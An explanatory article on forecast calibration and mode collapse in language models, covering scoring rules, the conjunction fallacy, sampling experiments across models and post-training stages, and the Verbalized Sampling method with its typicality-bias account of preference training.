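# Why language models give one confident forecast, and how to get calibrated alternative futures from them

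## What a language model's forecast is, and what calibration asks of it

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution learned from text. People now ask language models about the future, such as whether a central bank will cut its rate, how fast an epidemic will grow, or when a builder will finish a bridge. The model usually replies with one coherent account of what will happen, even when it can also describe other outcomes and roughly how likely they are. Judging these replies requires ideas from meteorology and psychology. Around 1950, meteorologists worked out how to grade forecasts stated as probabilities, and psychologists later studied why people find a detailed story about the future more believable than a bare claim.

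Suppose a city has started building a tram line and plans to open it by the end of 2028. When will the line open?

One answer is a story. The council keeps the project funded through 2027, the contractor finishes the track in the spring of 2028, the trams arrive that summer, test runs reveal no serious fault, and the regulator licenses the line in time for an October opening. Another answer is a single probability: 40% that the line opens by the end of 2028. The fullest answer is a partition, meaning a list of outcomes of which exactly one will happen, with a probability for each:

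| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| The line opens by the end of 2028 | 40% |
| It opens in 2029 | 30% |
| It opens in 2030 or later | 20% |
| None of the above, for instance because the city cancels it | 10% |

The last row, the residual outcome, makes the list complete, so the probabilities add up to 100%. Someone thinking of renting a shop on the route needs this table. The story gives her a scenario (an outcome and the events that lead to it) but no idea how much to rely on it. She can infer from the 40% alone that the line will probably be late, but not how late. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who held that ignoring uncertainty generally causes the largest possible loss in a forecast's quality and value.

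### From one token to a whole answer

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains how a language model writes, using the phrase "So long and thanks for". In its example, the model gives "all" a 44% probability of being the next word and "the" 33%, with the rest spread over other words. The program then draws a word at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. If it draws "all", it adds the word to the text and computes new probabilities for the word after that, and "the" now has 77%. It repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

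Every choice therefore changes what is likely to follow. Once an answer about the tram contains the words "opens in October 2028", the next paragraph is much more likely to describe the crowd at the ceremony than a cancelled contract. This largely explains why a single answer contains only one story, but not why a second answer to the same prompt should repeat it. A new sample could start with a delay and remain consistent with it. If most answers still describe the same typical outcome, which researchers call mode collapse, the cause must lie in the distribution, and so in the training that shaped it.

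A language model's forecast also involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. In a 2023 post on forecasting with language models, Laird imagines asking a chatbot how likely it is that a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The model might write "90%" while giving the text "90%" a probability of only 80%. The 80% is the probability that the model will write that answer, while the 90% is its stated probability that a human will reach Mars by then. We can judge whether to trust stated probabilities only by checking many of them against what happened.

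In pre-training, the first of two main training phases, a language model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. The result is called a base model. Pre-training reduces the model's loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. A model that gave the true next token 50% incurs a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 1% incurs 4.6. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this to argue that pre-training leads towards calibrated probabilities. If a base model gave somewhat too much probability to all the texts it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss, so a training process that keeps finding small improvements should find this one. Their proof covers a weak form of calibration, at a single cut-off between likely and unlikely texts.

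The result is also about text. If nine in ten newspaper articles repeat the city's promise of a 2028 opening, a perfect base model will write "2028" nine times in ten when it continues such an article, regardless of how often tram projects open on time. Articles written after the fact include that record, so the model may well have learned it too. But the training loss doesn't require the model to use the record when a user asks for a forecast.

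Post-training turns the base model into an assistant and changes what the training rewards. Jurafsky and Martin describe instruction tuning, which trains the model further to imitate suitable responses to questions and commands. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two more methods. In one, developers collect people's preferences between answers, train a second model to predict them, and use its ratings as the reward, which favors responses that people like. The other, newer method rewards answers that pass a program's check, such as the correct result of a calculation. A developer can design a check that rewards honest probabilities, but must do so deliberately.

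Suppose that a model's information supports the tram table above and an examiner asks for the year, giving one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. "2028" earns 0.4 points on average, "2029" earns 0.3, and "I don't know" earns zero. A reply that gives 2028 as the most likely year and adds the chances of the others can't score higher than "2028" alone, and a strict examiner may mark it down. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine use this kind of grading and give no credit for "I don't know".

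Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses nine points, so a guess with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 − 0.6 × 9 = −5 on average, and declining to answer scores better. This would discourage bluffing, but the model would still give only an answer or a refusal, and the shopkeeper wants neither. The argument is also about questions with known answers, and it assumes developers tune their models towards the benchmarks on which others will judge them. That assumption is plausible, but an argument about incentives can't show how large the effect on forecasts is.

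### Calibrated and still useless

*Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, defines a forecasting method as calibrated if the events it gives probability p happen with relative frequency p. For example, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance should happen. A single event can't show whether a method is calibrated, so the tram opening on time would not make the 40% forecast wrong.

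Four hypothetical weather forecasters illustrate what the definition requires and what it omits. All four give a daily chance of rain for the same 100 days, and it rains on 30 of those days.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Ana | 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Ben | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Cleo | 20% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
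| Cleo | 45% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Dan | 0% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Dan | 100% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

Ana is perfectly calibrated. Dan is overconfident: it rains on 10% of the days he calls certain to be dry, and it doesn't rain on 40% of the days he calls certain to be wet. Cleo is underconfident because her forecasts are too close to the middle. Her average forecast still equals the share of rainy days, 30%, so she would pass a check that compared only averages. Kalai and colleagues call that check a minimal requirement and contrast it with a stricter one that the statistician Philip Dawid set out in 1982. Cleo fails Dawid's test because it requires her forecasts to match the frequency of rain separately at each probability she states.

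Ben passes the calibration test because he says 30% every morning and it rains on 30% of days. But a farmer who wants to know when to cut hay learns nothing from him after the first morning. Ben's 30% is the base rate, the frequency with which similar events have happened in the past. A base rate is a very good starting point, but a forecaster who can get more information should use it to adjust the forecast.

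Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, also showed that calibration alone can't distinguish an informed forecaster from an uninformed one. They ran a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, the computer drew a number representing the current state of the atmosphere, then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on that number. An ideal forecaster saw the number and issued exactly that curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes, a curve with twice the variance. Both passed the standard calibration check, which requires outcomes to fall below a forecaster's 10% value a tenth of the time, below the 50% value half the time, and likewise along the whole range. Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed that forecasters make their distributions as narrow, or "sharp", as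 possible, subject to calibration. Without that condition, a forecaster could do best by putting all the probability on one outcome, however often that outcome failed to occur.

For yes-or-no questions, a sharp and calibrated forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones and gives each group a probability that matches how often its events happen. Ana and Dan sort the days equally well and differ only in the probabilities they assign.

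### Grading a probability

The Brier score combines both demands in one number. For a yes-or-no question, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives it as (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

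Over the 100 days Ana averages 0.15, Cleo 0.165, Ben 0.21 and Dan 0.22. Dan can tell wet days from dry ones as well as Ana can, but his false certainty makes his score worse than that of Ben, who says 30% every day. Cleo's excessive caution hurts her score much less here, though that comparison depends on how far she and Dan each stray from Ana's forecasts. If Cleo had said 30% on both groups of days, she would have had Ben's score.

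The score is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried about forecasters who "play the system", because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, and saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are double the modern ones; the same sum works for more than two outcomes.) Brier also recognised the problem with Ben's forecasts, noting that a good match between stated and observed frequencies doesn't establish how useful forecasts are, and that the most useful ones are generally close to 0% or 100%.

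Why can't a forecaster play this system? Suppose she believes that an event has probability q but states p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She cannot change the last term, which reflects how uncertain the event is. The term (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, when she states exactly what she believes. If she believes the probability is 70%, her average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50%, and 0.30 for stating 100%. Waghmare and Ziegel call a rule proper if no other statement has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse one, as is the case for the Brier score.

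Some scoring rules that look just as reasonable reward overconfidence. Suppose the penalty were the distance between p and y instead of its square. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely would then expect an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for forecasting 70%, but only 0.30 for forecasting 100%. The rule rewards people for rounding their best guess up to certainty, and right-or-wrong grading gives test-takers the same incentive.

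The logarithmic score is minus the log of the probability given to what occurred. Waghmare and Ziegel list it among the strictly proper scoring rules, which also include the Brier score. Pre-training uses the logarithmic score, so language models are already trained with a proper scoring rule, but it measures how well they predict text rather than events. For quantities, such as a number of cases or a price, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold.

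### Five likely steps, one unlikely story

The tram story had five steps: funding, track, trams, tests, licence. Let each be 80% likely given that the earlier ones went to plan. Each step is then the best guess at its point in the story, and by a wide margin. The probability of the whole is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33.

If a story has five steps, each 80% likely to go right when the earlier ones have, the chance that the whole story happens is about one in three. It may still be the most likely single story. Five steps that can each go right or wrong make 32 possible courses of events. If the later steps stay 80% likely even after an earlier failure, the course in which everything goes right is four times as likely as any course with exactly one failure, each of which has a probability of about 8%. In that case, a model that describes every step going right has picked the most likely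 of the 32 courses, even though that course will probably not happen.

The 33% also differs from the 40% in the table because it is the probability of a single story, while the 40% is the total probability of all the stories in which the line opens on time. In another of those stories, the trams come late and the city borrows some from a neighbour.

Adding a detail to a story either lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged. Suppose the answer adds that a coming election pushes the council to hurry the work, which is also 80% likely given the rest of the story. The story's probability drops from 33% to 26%, but most readers will find it more convincing because it now explains why the opening is on time.

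Tversky and Kahneman measured this effect in professional forecasters in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983). In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the geometric mean estimates were 0.47% for both and 0.14% for the suspension. Students in a similar test gave 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to such a flood after an earthquake in California.

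The blog post *Conjunction Fallacy* argues that nothing prompted people to read the bare version as "a suspension without an invasion", because each group saw only one of the two statements. Tversky and Kahneman tentatively suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely the effect is once the cause has happened, and that this higher figure then raises their estimate for the pair.

Tversky and Kahneman also point out that judging by scenarios favours an outcome that comes about through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. The tram could be late for dozens of small reasons. None would make a convincing story, but together they make a delay more probable than an on-time arrival. Tversky and Kahneman grant that scenarios stimulate the imagination and can show that an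 outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main instrument for setting probabilities. The experiments tested people, so the results don't establish that language models make the same error. Models may still make it, because people wrote most of the text they learn from and rate the answers in preference training.

### Where a forecast can fail

An answer about the future can disappoint in three separate ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

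A forecast may leave out alternatives. The answer describes the October opening but omits an opening in 2029 and cancellation. Such omissions can be found by comparing the outcomes in the answer, or in many answers to the same prompt, with a complete partition of the possible outcomes. This comparison doesn't require a scoring rule.

A forecast can also include all the alternatives but give them the wrong probabilities. For example, a model might list all four outcomes in the tram table but put 75% on the first because it relied on the city's timetable without considering how often such projects finish on time. Adding more outcomes to the list won't fix this. Detecting the error requires testing the model on many questions with known outcomes, then checking its probabilities with a calibration table and a Brier score.

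An answer can also combine sound analysis with a poor number. Suppose the reasoning in an answer from late 2028 is that the track is ready, the trams have arrived, the tests went well and the regulator has issued the licence, so the line is all but certain to open before the new year. The stated probability, however, is 70%. That mismatch will probably worsen the Brier score, but the score can't distinguish this answer from one that misjudged the evidence. To tell them apart, somebody has to compare the reasoning with the final figure.

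## The same answer every time: drawing from a distribution and describing it

You could try to get several futures from a language model by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Suppose a model gives the tram line a 40% chance of opening by the end of 2028. If each answer were a fair draw from the model's own probabilities, about forty answers in a hundred would describe an opening by then, and the rest would describe delays or a cancellation. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this with targets simple enough to check exactly and found that repeated answers usually didn't behave like fair draws.

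### Seventy A's and thirty B's

Most of their tests used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Each prompt stated a distribution, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and asked for one answer. They sent the same prompt 200 times in separate calls and compared the tally of answers with the stated distribution.

Their measure of error is the total variation distance. For each option, take the difference between its target probability P(x) and its share of the answers Q(x), ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the sum:

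TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The result is the share of answers that would have to change for the tally to match the target. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. With 200 calls and a 70/30 target, even a perfect random generator would score about 0.03 on average.

| Target | GPT-4o's most frequent answer | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30% | A, in 100% of calls | 0.30 |
| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | the first, in 98% | 0.48 |
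| 1 or 5 with equal chance, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1, in 100% | 0.50 |
| Five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% | the first, in 100% | 0.60 |
| 1 to 5 with equal chance | a single number, in 94% | 0.74 |

GPT-4o did take the prompt into account. When Jang and colleagues swapped the two percentages, it answered B 200 times out of 200, and on the third target it never gave the forbidden 2, 3 or 4. It used the probabilities to identify the most likely option, then gave that option every time. When no option was more likely than the others, it still gave some answers far more often. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney and Wails (2025) found a related mismatch in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat. On ten prompts such as rolling a die, every answer was a possible outcome, but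 the models' token probabilities didn't match the odds.

Yet GPT-4o gave 70% and 30% when asked in a single call to describe the 70/30 distribution. Jang and colleagues compared ten prompts on five targets to see whether better wording could make the draws match the description.

| What the prompt asked for | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| One answer, with no further help | 0.52 |
| One answer, after a report of the model's own skewed tally | 0.47 |
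| One answer, after an apology for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
| One answer, after a report on how "the assistant" had skewed its answers | 0.50 |
| One answer, after a warning about mode collapse | 0.52 |
| One answer, after 20 example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| One answer, after silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| One answer, worked out from a random number between 0 and 1 | 0.48 |
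| A list of 20 answers | 0.03 |
| The probabilities themselves | 0.03 |

With the random-number prompt, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls for the 70/30 target. The prompt has the model pick a number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number is below 0.7, which would give A about 70% of the time if the numbers were uniformly random. GPT-4o applied the rule correctly in every call, but it picked only numbers between 0.23 and 0.65.

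The list of 20 is another way of describing the distribution, not twenty draws from it. GPT-4o wrote ten lists in separate calls and put the answers in almost the same order each time, and its lists of coin flips tended to alternate heads and tails. When the prompt asked for a list of only one answer, the error rose back to between 0.30 and 0.60.

The comparison favored describing, because the prompt had already given the percentages and the model only needed to repeat them. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that describing is easier, but they argue that people who simulate surveys or populations rely on drawing from the distribution, usually without checking that it works.

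### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

The standard way to make a model's answers more varied is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the program spreads its choices. For each possible next token the model computes a score, called a logit. The program divides the scores by the temperature T before it turns them into probabilities, so if A's score is g higher than B's, then

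P(A) / P(B) = e^(g/T).

With the 70/30 prompt, Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms). At T = 1, that makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. At T = 2, the highest setting OpenAI allows, A is still about 1,600 times as likely, and 200 calls will usually produce 200 A's. The right proportions would need e^(g/T) = 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and therefore

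T = g / ln 2.33 = 14.75 / 0.847 ≈ 17.

A gap of 14 would need a temperature of 16.5. Even the smallest gap they measured, 3.75 on the three-way target, would need a temperature of about 7 to match the target ratio between the top two options. When the target gives the options equal chances, no temperature works, because any gap leaves one option ahead.

Oddly, telling GPT-4o to answer B 30% of the time made B even less likely. Without that instruction, the gap between A and B was only 6.5.

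Removing the limit of 2 wouldn't solve the problem, because A and B aren't the only tokens. Suppose that 100,000 other tokens each score 30 below A. At T = 1, the chance of drawing any of them is about one in a hundred million. At T = 17, each has 17% of A's weight, so together they outweigh A by about 17,000 to one, and the reply is almost certainly gibberish.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied this problem in longer answers from 14 models. A typical next-token distribution has a few very likely tokens and a long tail that mixes sensible and senseless continuations. Raising the temperature makes both kinds more likely. Cutting off the tail removes the nonsense but also many sensible alternatives, and these losses multiply as the text gets longer. Under simplifying assumptions about the shape of the distribution, the researchers prove that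 if nearly every answer has to make sense, each point where the text could branch cuts the effective variety at least roughly in half. Ten such points would leave about a thousandth of the possible variety, and a story about the future contains many more than ten.

The distribution does contain alternatives. Banayeeanzade and colleagues had another model judge which tokens led to sensible text, and kept only those for the first two steps. The finished texts differed more in meaning than with any standard setting, but this took many extra model calls, far more than someone asking about a tram would make. Newer models still repeat the same answer. When asked for a random city in the world, GPT-5.5 repeatedly named Valparaíso in Chile.

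### What post-training does to the draw

Pre-training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text, so a base model should draw from a distribution more accurately than the assistant built from it. Jang and colleagues compared the two in three families of small open models, again on five targets.

| Family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
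| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models did better, but each still missed two of the five targets by more than 0.20. Tuning didn't always increase the error; on the 70/30 target, Llama's fell from 0.15 to 0.02. According to its public description, Mistral's model had no training on human feedback, so raters' preference for typical answers can't be the whole explanation.

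In OLMo-2, whose developers published every stage of its training, the error grew at each stage after the base model. The mean distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 0.442 after training with rewards that a program checks. Each stage starts from the one before, so we can't use these figures to work out what any stage would do on its own. The pattern may also differ in other models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, the next generation, including some trained only with program-checked rewards, without instruction tuning or preference training. According to a later paper's summary of this work, some lines of models lose most variety in instruction tuning and others in preference training.

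Further training alone probably doesn't do the same damage. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on trillions of extra tokens that weren't instructions and still scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model.

A final experiment varied the amount of post-training directly. A model is a very large set of numbers, its weights. Jang and colleagues took the difference between the tuned weights and the base weights, multiplied it by a factor α, and added it back to the base:

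weights = base + α × (tuned − base).

At α = 0 this is the base model, at α = 1 the tuned model, and at α = 1.25 a model that has moved 25% further in the same direction. For Qwen2.5, the error rose from 0.198 at α = 0 to 0.291 at 0.5, 0.459 at 1 and 0.519 at 1.25. For OLMo-2's instruction tuning, it rose from 0.236 to 0.254, 0.317 and 0.410 at the same values of α. The experiment also avoids a weakness of the family comparison, which gave the base models three worked examples and the tuned models none. Here every version got the same prompt, so the change in weights must have caused the change in answers. Jang and colleagues couldn't repeat the experiment on large commercial models because companies rarely release their base models.

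### Surveys, where the prompt doesn't give the answer

Some social scientists use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They describe a person to the model, ask it to answer as that person, repeat this for many invented people and pool the answers. This is a fairer test of whether a model can describe a distribution, because the prompt no longer contains it.

Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They first had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different people, each defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. They also asked it, in a single call, what share of the public would choose each answer. The pooled answers differed from Pew's results by 0.46 on average, and the direct estimates by 0.22.

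The researchers tested 100 pairs of a question and an invented person, repeating each 50 times, and 57 pairs produced the same answer every time. A real person would probably repeat her answer too, so the repetition isn't a fault in itself. But the six facts describing each invented person fit many people who disagree with each other, and the pooled results lost that disagreement. Replacing the invented people with profiles of Pew's actual respondents didn't help (the error was 0.48). Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 on a subset of 13 questions only reduced the error from 0.479 to 0.463.

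Changing the question worked better. Shuffling the order of the options and varying the phrasing on each call cut the average error on the 100 questions from 0.46 to 0.36, while changes in spacing and punctuation did almost nothing. A different wording can change which answer the model is most likely to give, so the pooled answers come closer to the real spread. Someone who wants varied forecasts could easily do the same, although the proportions would still depend partly on which wordings they chose.

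Describing the distribution gave a lower error than drawing from it even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst (0.34 versus 0.49). Still, an overall average error of 0.22 means that GPT-4o's descriptions put more than a fifth of the probability on the wrong answers. GPT-4o may also have read about some of these polls during training.

### Prompts and models that do better

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) presents a prompt that makes capable models sample much more faithfully, so "cannot sample" is too strong as a general claim. The prompt tells the model to write a random string of characters, then use the string to choose. For a 70/30 target, the model could add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by 100, and answer A if the remainder is below 70.

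This works because a sum combines many small amounts of randomness. A model that nearly always picks a number close to 0.46 makes only one random choice, but it makes dozens when it writes a long string. Misaki and Akiba prove that if the characters are independent and none is too lopsided, the error shrinks with each character added. For a choice between two options, if each character's odd-or-even split is 75 to 25, ten characters guarantee an error of at most about 0.0005, so any noticeable deviation in a tally comes from the limited number of samples.

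The researchers tested five models on several targets, with ten runs of 100 calls each. When simulating a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt answered tails on every call in all ten runs. With the random string, its typical error fell to about that of a run with 43 heads instead of 30. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did about as well as a computer's random number generator.

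Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found prompting less effective in *Sample What You Say*. The best training-free method they tried removed only 19% of the error. But they used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and Misaki and Akiba warn that models below about 8 billion often fail to carry out the arithmetic. The two results are consistent, because the method only works if the model can do that arithmetic.

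The collapse also varies a lot between models. Jang and colleagues repeated their tests on five more models, and plain requests for a draw missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 every time it was asked to pick a number from 1 to 100. GPT-5.4's most frequent answer, 73, came up in only 11% of calls, and on the 70/30 target its most frequent answer came up 77% of the time, fairly close to the intended 70%. When the prompt asked for a list of 20, all five models came within 0.05 of every target.

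Some models vary their answers too much. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two of a model's answers to the same prompt matched, and compared that with the rate for two people's answers. On three large opinion surveys, three of their four small models gave matching answers too often, with median rates 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. On programming problems, they measured how similar two solutions were, and found that both Gemma models were too repetitive and both Qwen models were too varied.

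After roughly 3,000 training examples of real survey answers, all four models' median rates came within 10% of the human level. Small amounts of data could make the match worse before more data improved it. A model can also have the right amount of variety by this measure and still favour the wrong answer, because two draws from a 70/30 distribution coincide with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and so do two draws from a 30/70 one.

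Training on the target distribution itself avoids that ambiguity. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to draw numbers from mathematical distributions. The models' errors fell by a median factor of two to four on kinds of distribution they hadn't practised, and their replies to requests such as "name a random city" became more varied. Some models became worse at arithmetic.

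Arabi and colleagues changed the reward instead. Ordinary rewards grade each answer alone, so a model gets the most reward by repeating the best one. Theirs gives each answer in a group twice the difference between its target probability and its share of the other answers. Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and a group contains ten A's and one B. For each A, nine of the ten other answers are A's, so its reward is 2 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.4. For the lone B, none of the others are B's, so its reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6. Training therefore makes B more common until the shares match the target. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, this lowered the model's probability of heads from 68% to 4%, which is still eight times the target.

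### A hundred stories about one tram

Counting outcomes across a model's stories can produce a misleading forecast. A model that collapses the way GPT-4o did could write a hundred stories in which the tram opens in October 2028, each with a different mayor cutting the ribbon. Anyone who counted them would conclude that the line is certain to open on time, even if the same model would have put the chance at 40% when asked directly.

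The usual margin of error makes this worse. For a share of 40% in a hundred independent draws, the margin is about ten percentage points either way, but for a hundred identical outcomes the standard formula gives zero. The formula is valid only if the answers are independent draws from the distribution she cares about, and she learns little more from a hundred copies of the most likely story than from one.

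Agreement between the stories doesn't prove a fault, though. If the line is 98% likely to open on time, it should open on time in nearly all of them. And a user who simply asks when the tram will open hasn't asked for a random draw, so giving the most likely year every time is sensible. The prompts that GPT-4o failed, by contrast, explicitly called for less likely answers in proportion to their probability. The tests also used short answers, and Jang and colleagues leave long ones to later work.

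A model that accurately describes a 70/30 target may still describe the future inaccurately. The researchers set that target, so they could check the model's description against it. Nobody has set the tram's chances, and a model could report a 40% chance of it opening on time that faithfully reflects everything the model has learned, while projects like this one open on time only 15% of the time. The string prompt doesn't fix this, because it draws from whatever probabilities it receives, good or bad. Base models aren't necessarily better forecasters either, because repeating a stated 70/30 split takes no judgement about what will happen.

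## Asking for several answers with probabilities: Verbalized Sampling

If a model describes a distribution better than it draws from one, someone who wants several futures can ask it to describe the distribution. She can ask once for five possible dates when the tram will open, each with a probability, instead of asking the same question five times. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) named this method in *Verbalized Sampling* and tested it on poems, jokes, quiz questions and simulated conversations. They also proposed a theory of why models repeat themselves. *Verbalized Sampling* appeared in 2026 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

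### Raters and familiar text

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the raters whose choices guide preference training favour text that sounds familiar, even when it is no better than the alternative. They call this typicality bias. The idea rests on older findings in psychology that people come to like what they encounter often and more readily believe text that is easy to read.

As a measure of how familiar a text is, the researchers use the probability that a base model gives it. They then write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

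r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is how well the answer does the task, π_ref(y | x) is the base model's probability for that answer, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt. The typicality weight α sets how strongly typicality affects the reward. When α is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated answers, has separate scores for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. They found that the answer with the higher average log-probability per token tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The weight α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. At α = 0.57, an answer whose average is higher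 by 1 has a 1/(1 + e^(−0.57)) = 64% chance of getting the higher helpfulness score, instead of 50%.

Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear and well-organised answer may be both more helpful and more probable under the base model, in which case part of α reflects the answer's quality. Zhang and colleagues also tested four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These comparisons are weaker evidence about human taste because they didn't hold correctness fixed, and GPT-4 rather than people rated the answers in one dataset.

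### From a bias to a single answer

Preference training doesn't simply maximise the reward. It also penalises the model for moving away from the base model, and the penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution P is from another distribution Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)].

It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate. Training then looks for the model π with the highest average value of r minus β times its divergence from the base model. A large β keeps the model close to the base, while a small one lets it chase the reward. This problem has a known exact solution:

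π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

Now put in the reward with its typicality term. The factor e^(r/β) splits into three parts: e^(r_true/β), e^((α/β) log π_ref) and e^(ε/β). The middle part is just π_ref raised to the power α/β. The last part is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it disappears in the rescaling. That leaves

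π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × e^(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Answers of equal merit also have the same remaining reward factor, so among them π* is proportional to π_ref^γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to such a power widens the gaps between them.

Suppose a base model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three equally good answers, and γ = 5. Raising these probabilities to the fifth power gives 0.03125, 0.00243 and 0.00032, which add up to 0.034. Dividing each by that sum gives about 92%, 7% and 1%.

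| γ | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| 5 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

A was already the most likely answer, and the bias only decided between equally good answers. But with γ = 10, a user who asked a hundred times would probably see B at most once.

Sharpening by γ affects these three answers the same way as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, so raising the temperature to γ should undo it. If we could apply that temperature to whole answers, their probabilities would be proportional to π_ref × e^(r_true/(βγ)). The good answers would return to their original proportions, but the factor that suppresses bad answers would also weaken. This is consistent with models writing nonsense at very high temperatures.

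This kind of tie-breaking probably affects forecasts more than most answers. A rater comparing two predictions about a tram line can't check either, because the line hasn't opened. If both are well written, the one that repeats the familiar official date has an advantage. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, and HelpSteer's correctness ratings don't show how raters treat claims that nobody can check yet.

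The α measured on HelpSteer is a weight on the average log-probability per token, but the formula for γ uses a weight on the log-probability of the whole answer, so α must be converted first. In a 100-token answer the total is 100 times the average, so a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With β = 0.1, the formula gives γ = 6.7 without this conversion and 1.06 with it. The test supports the claim that raters tend to prefer typical text, but it doesn't show that γ is anywhere near 5.

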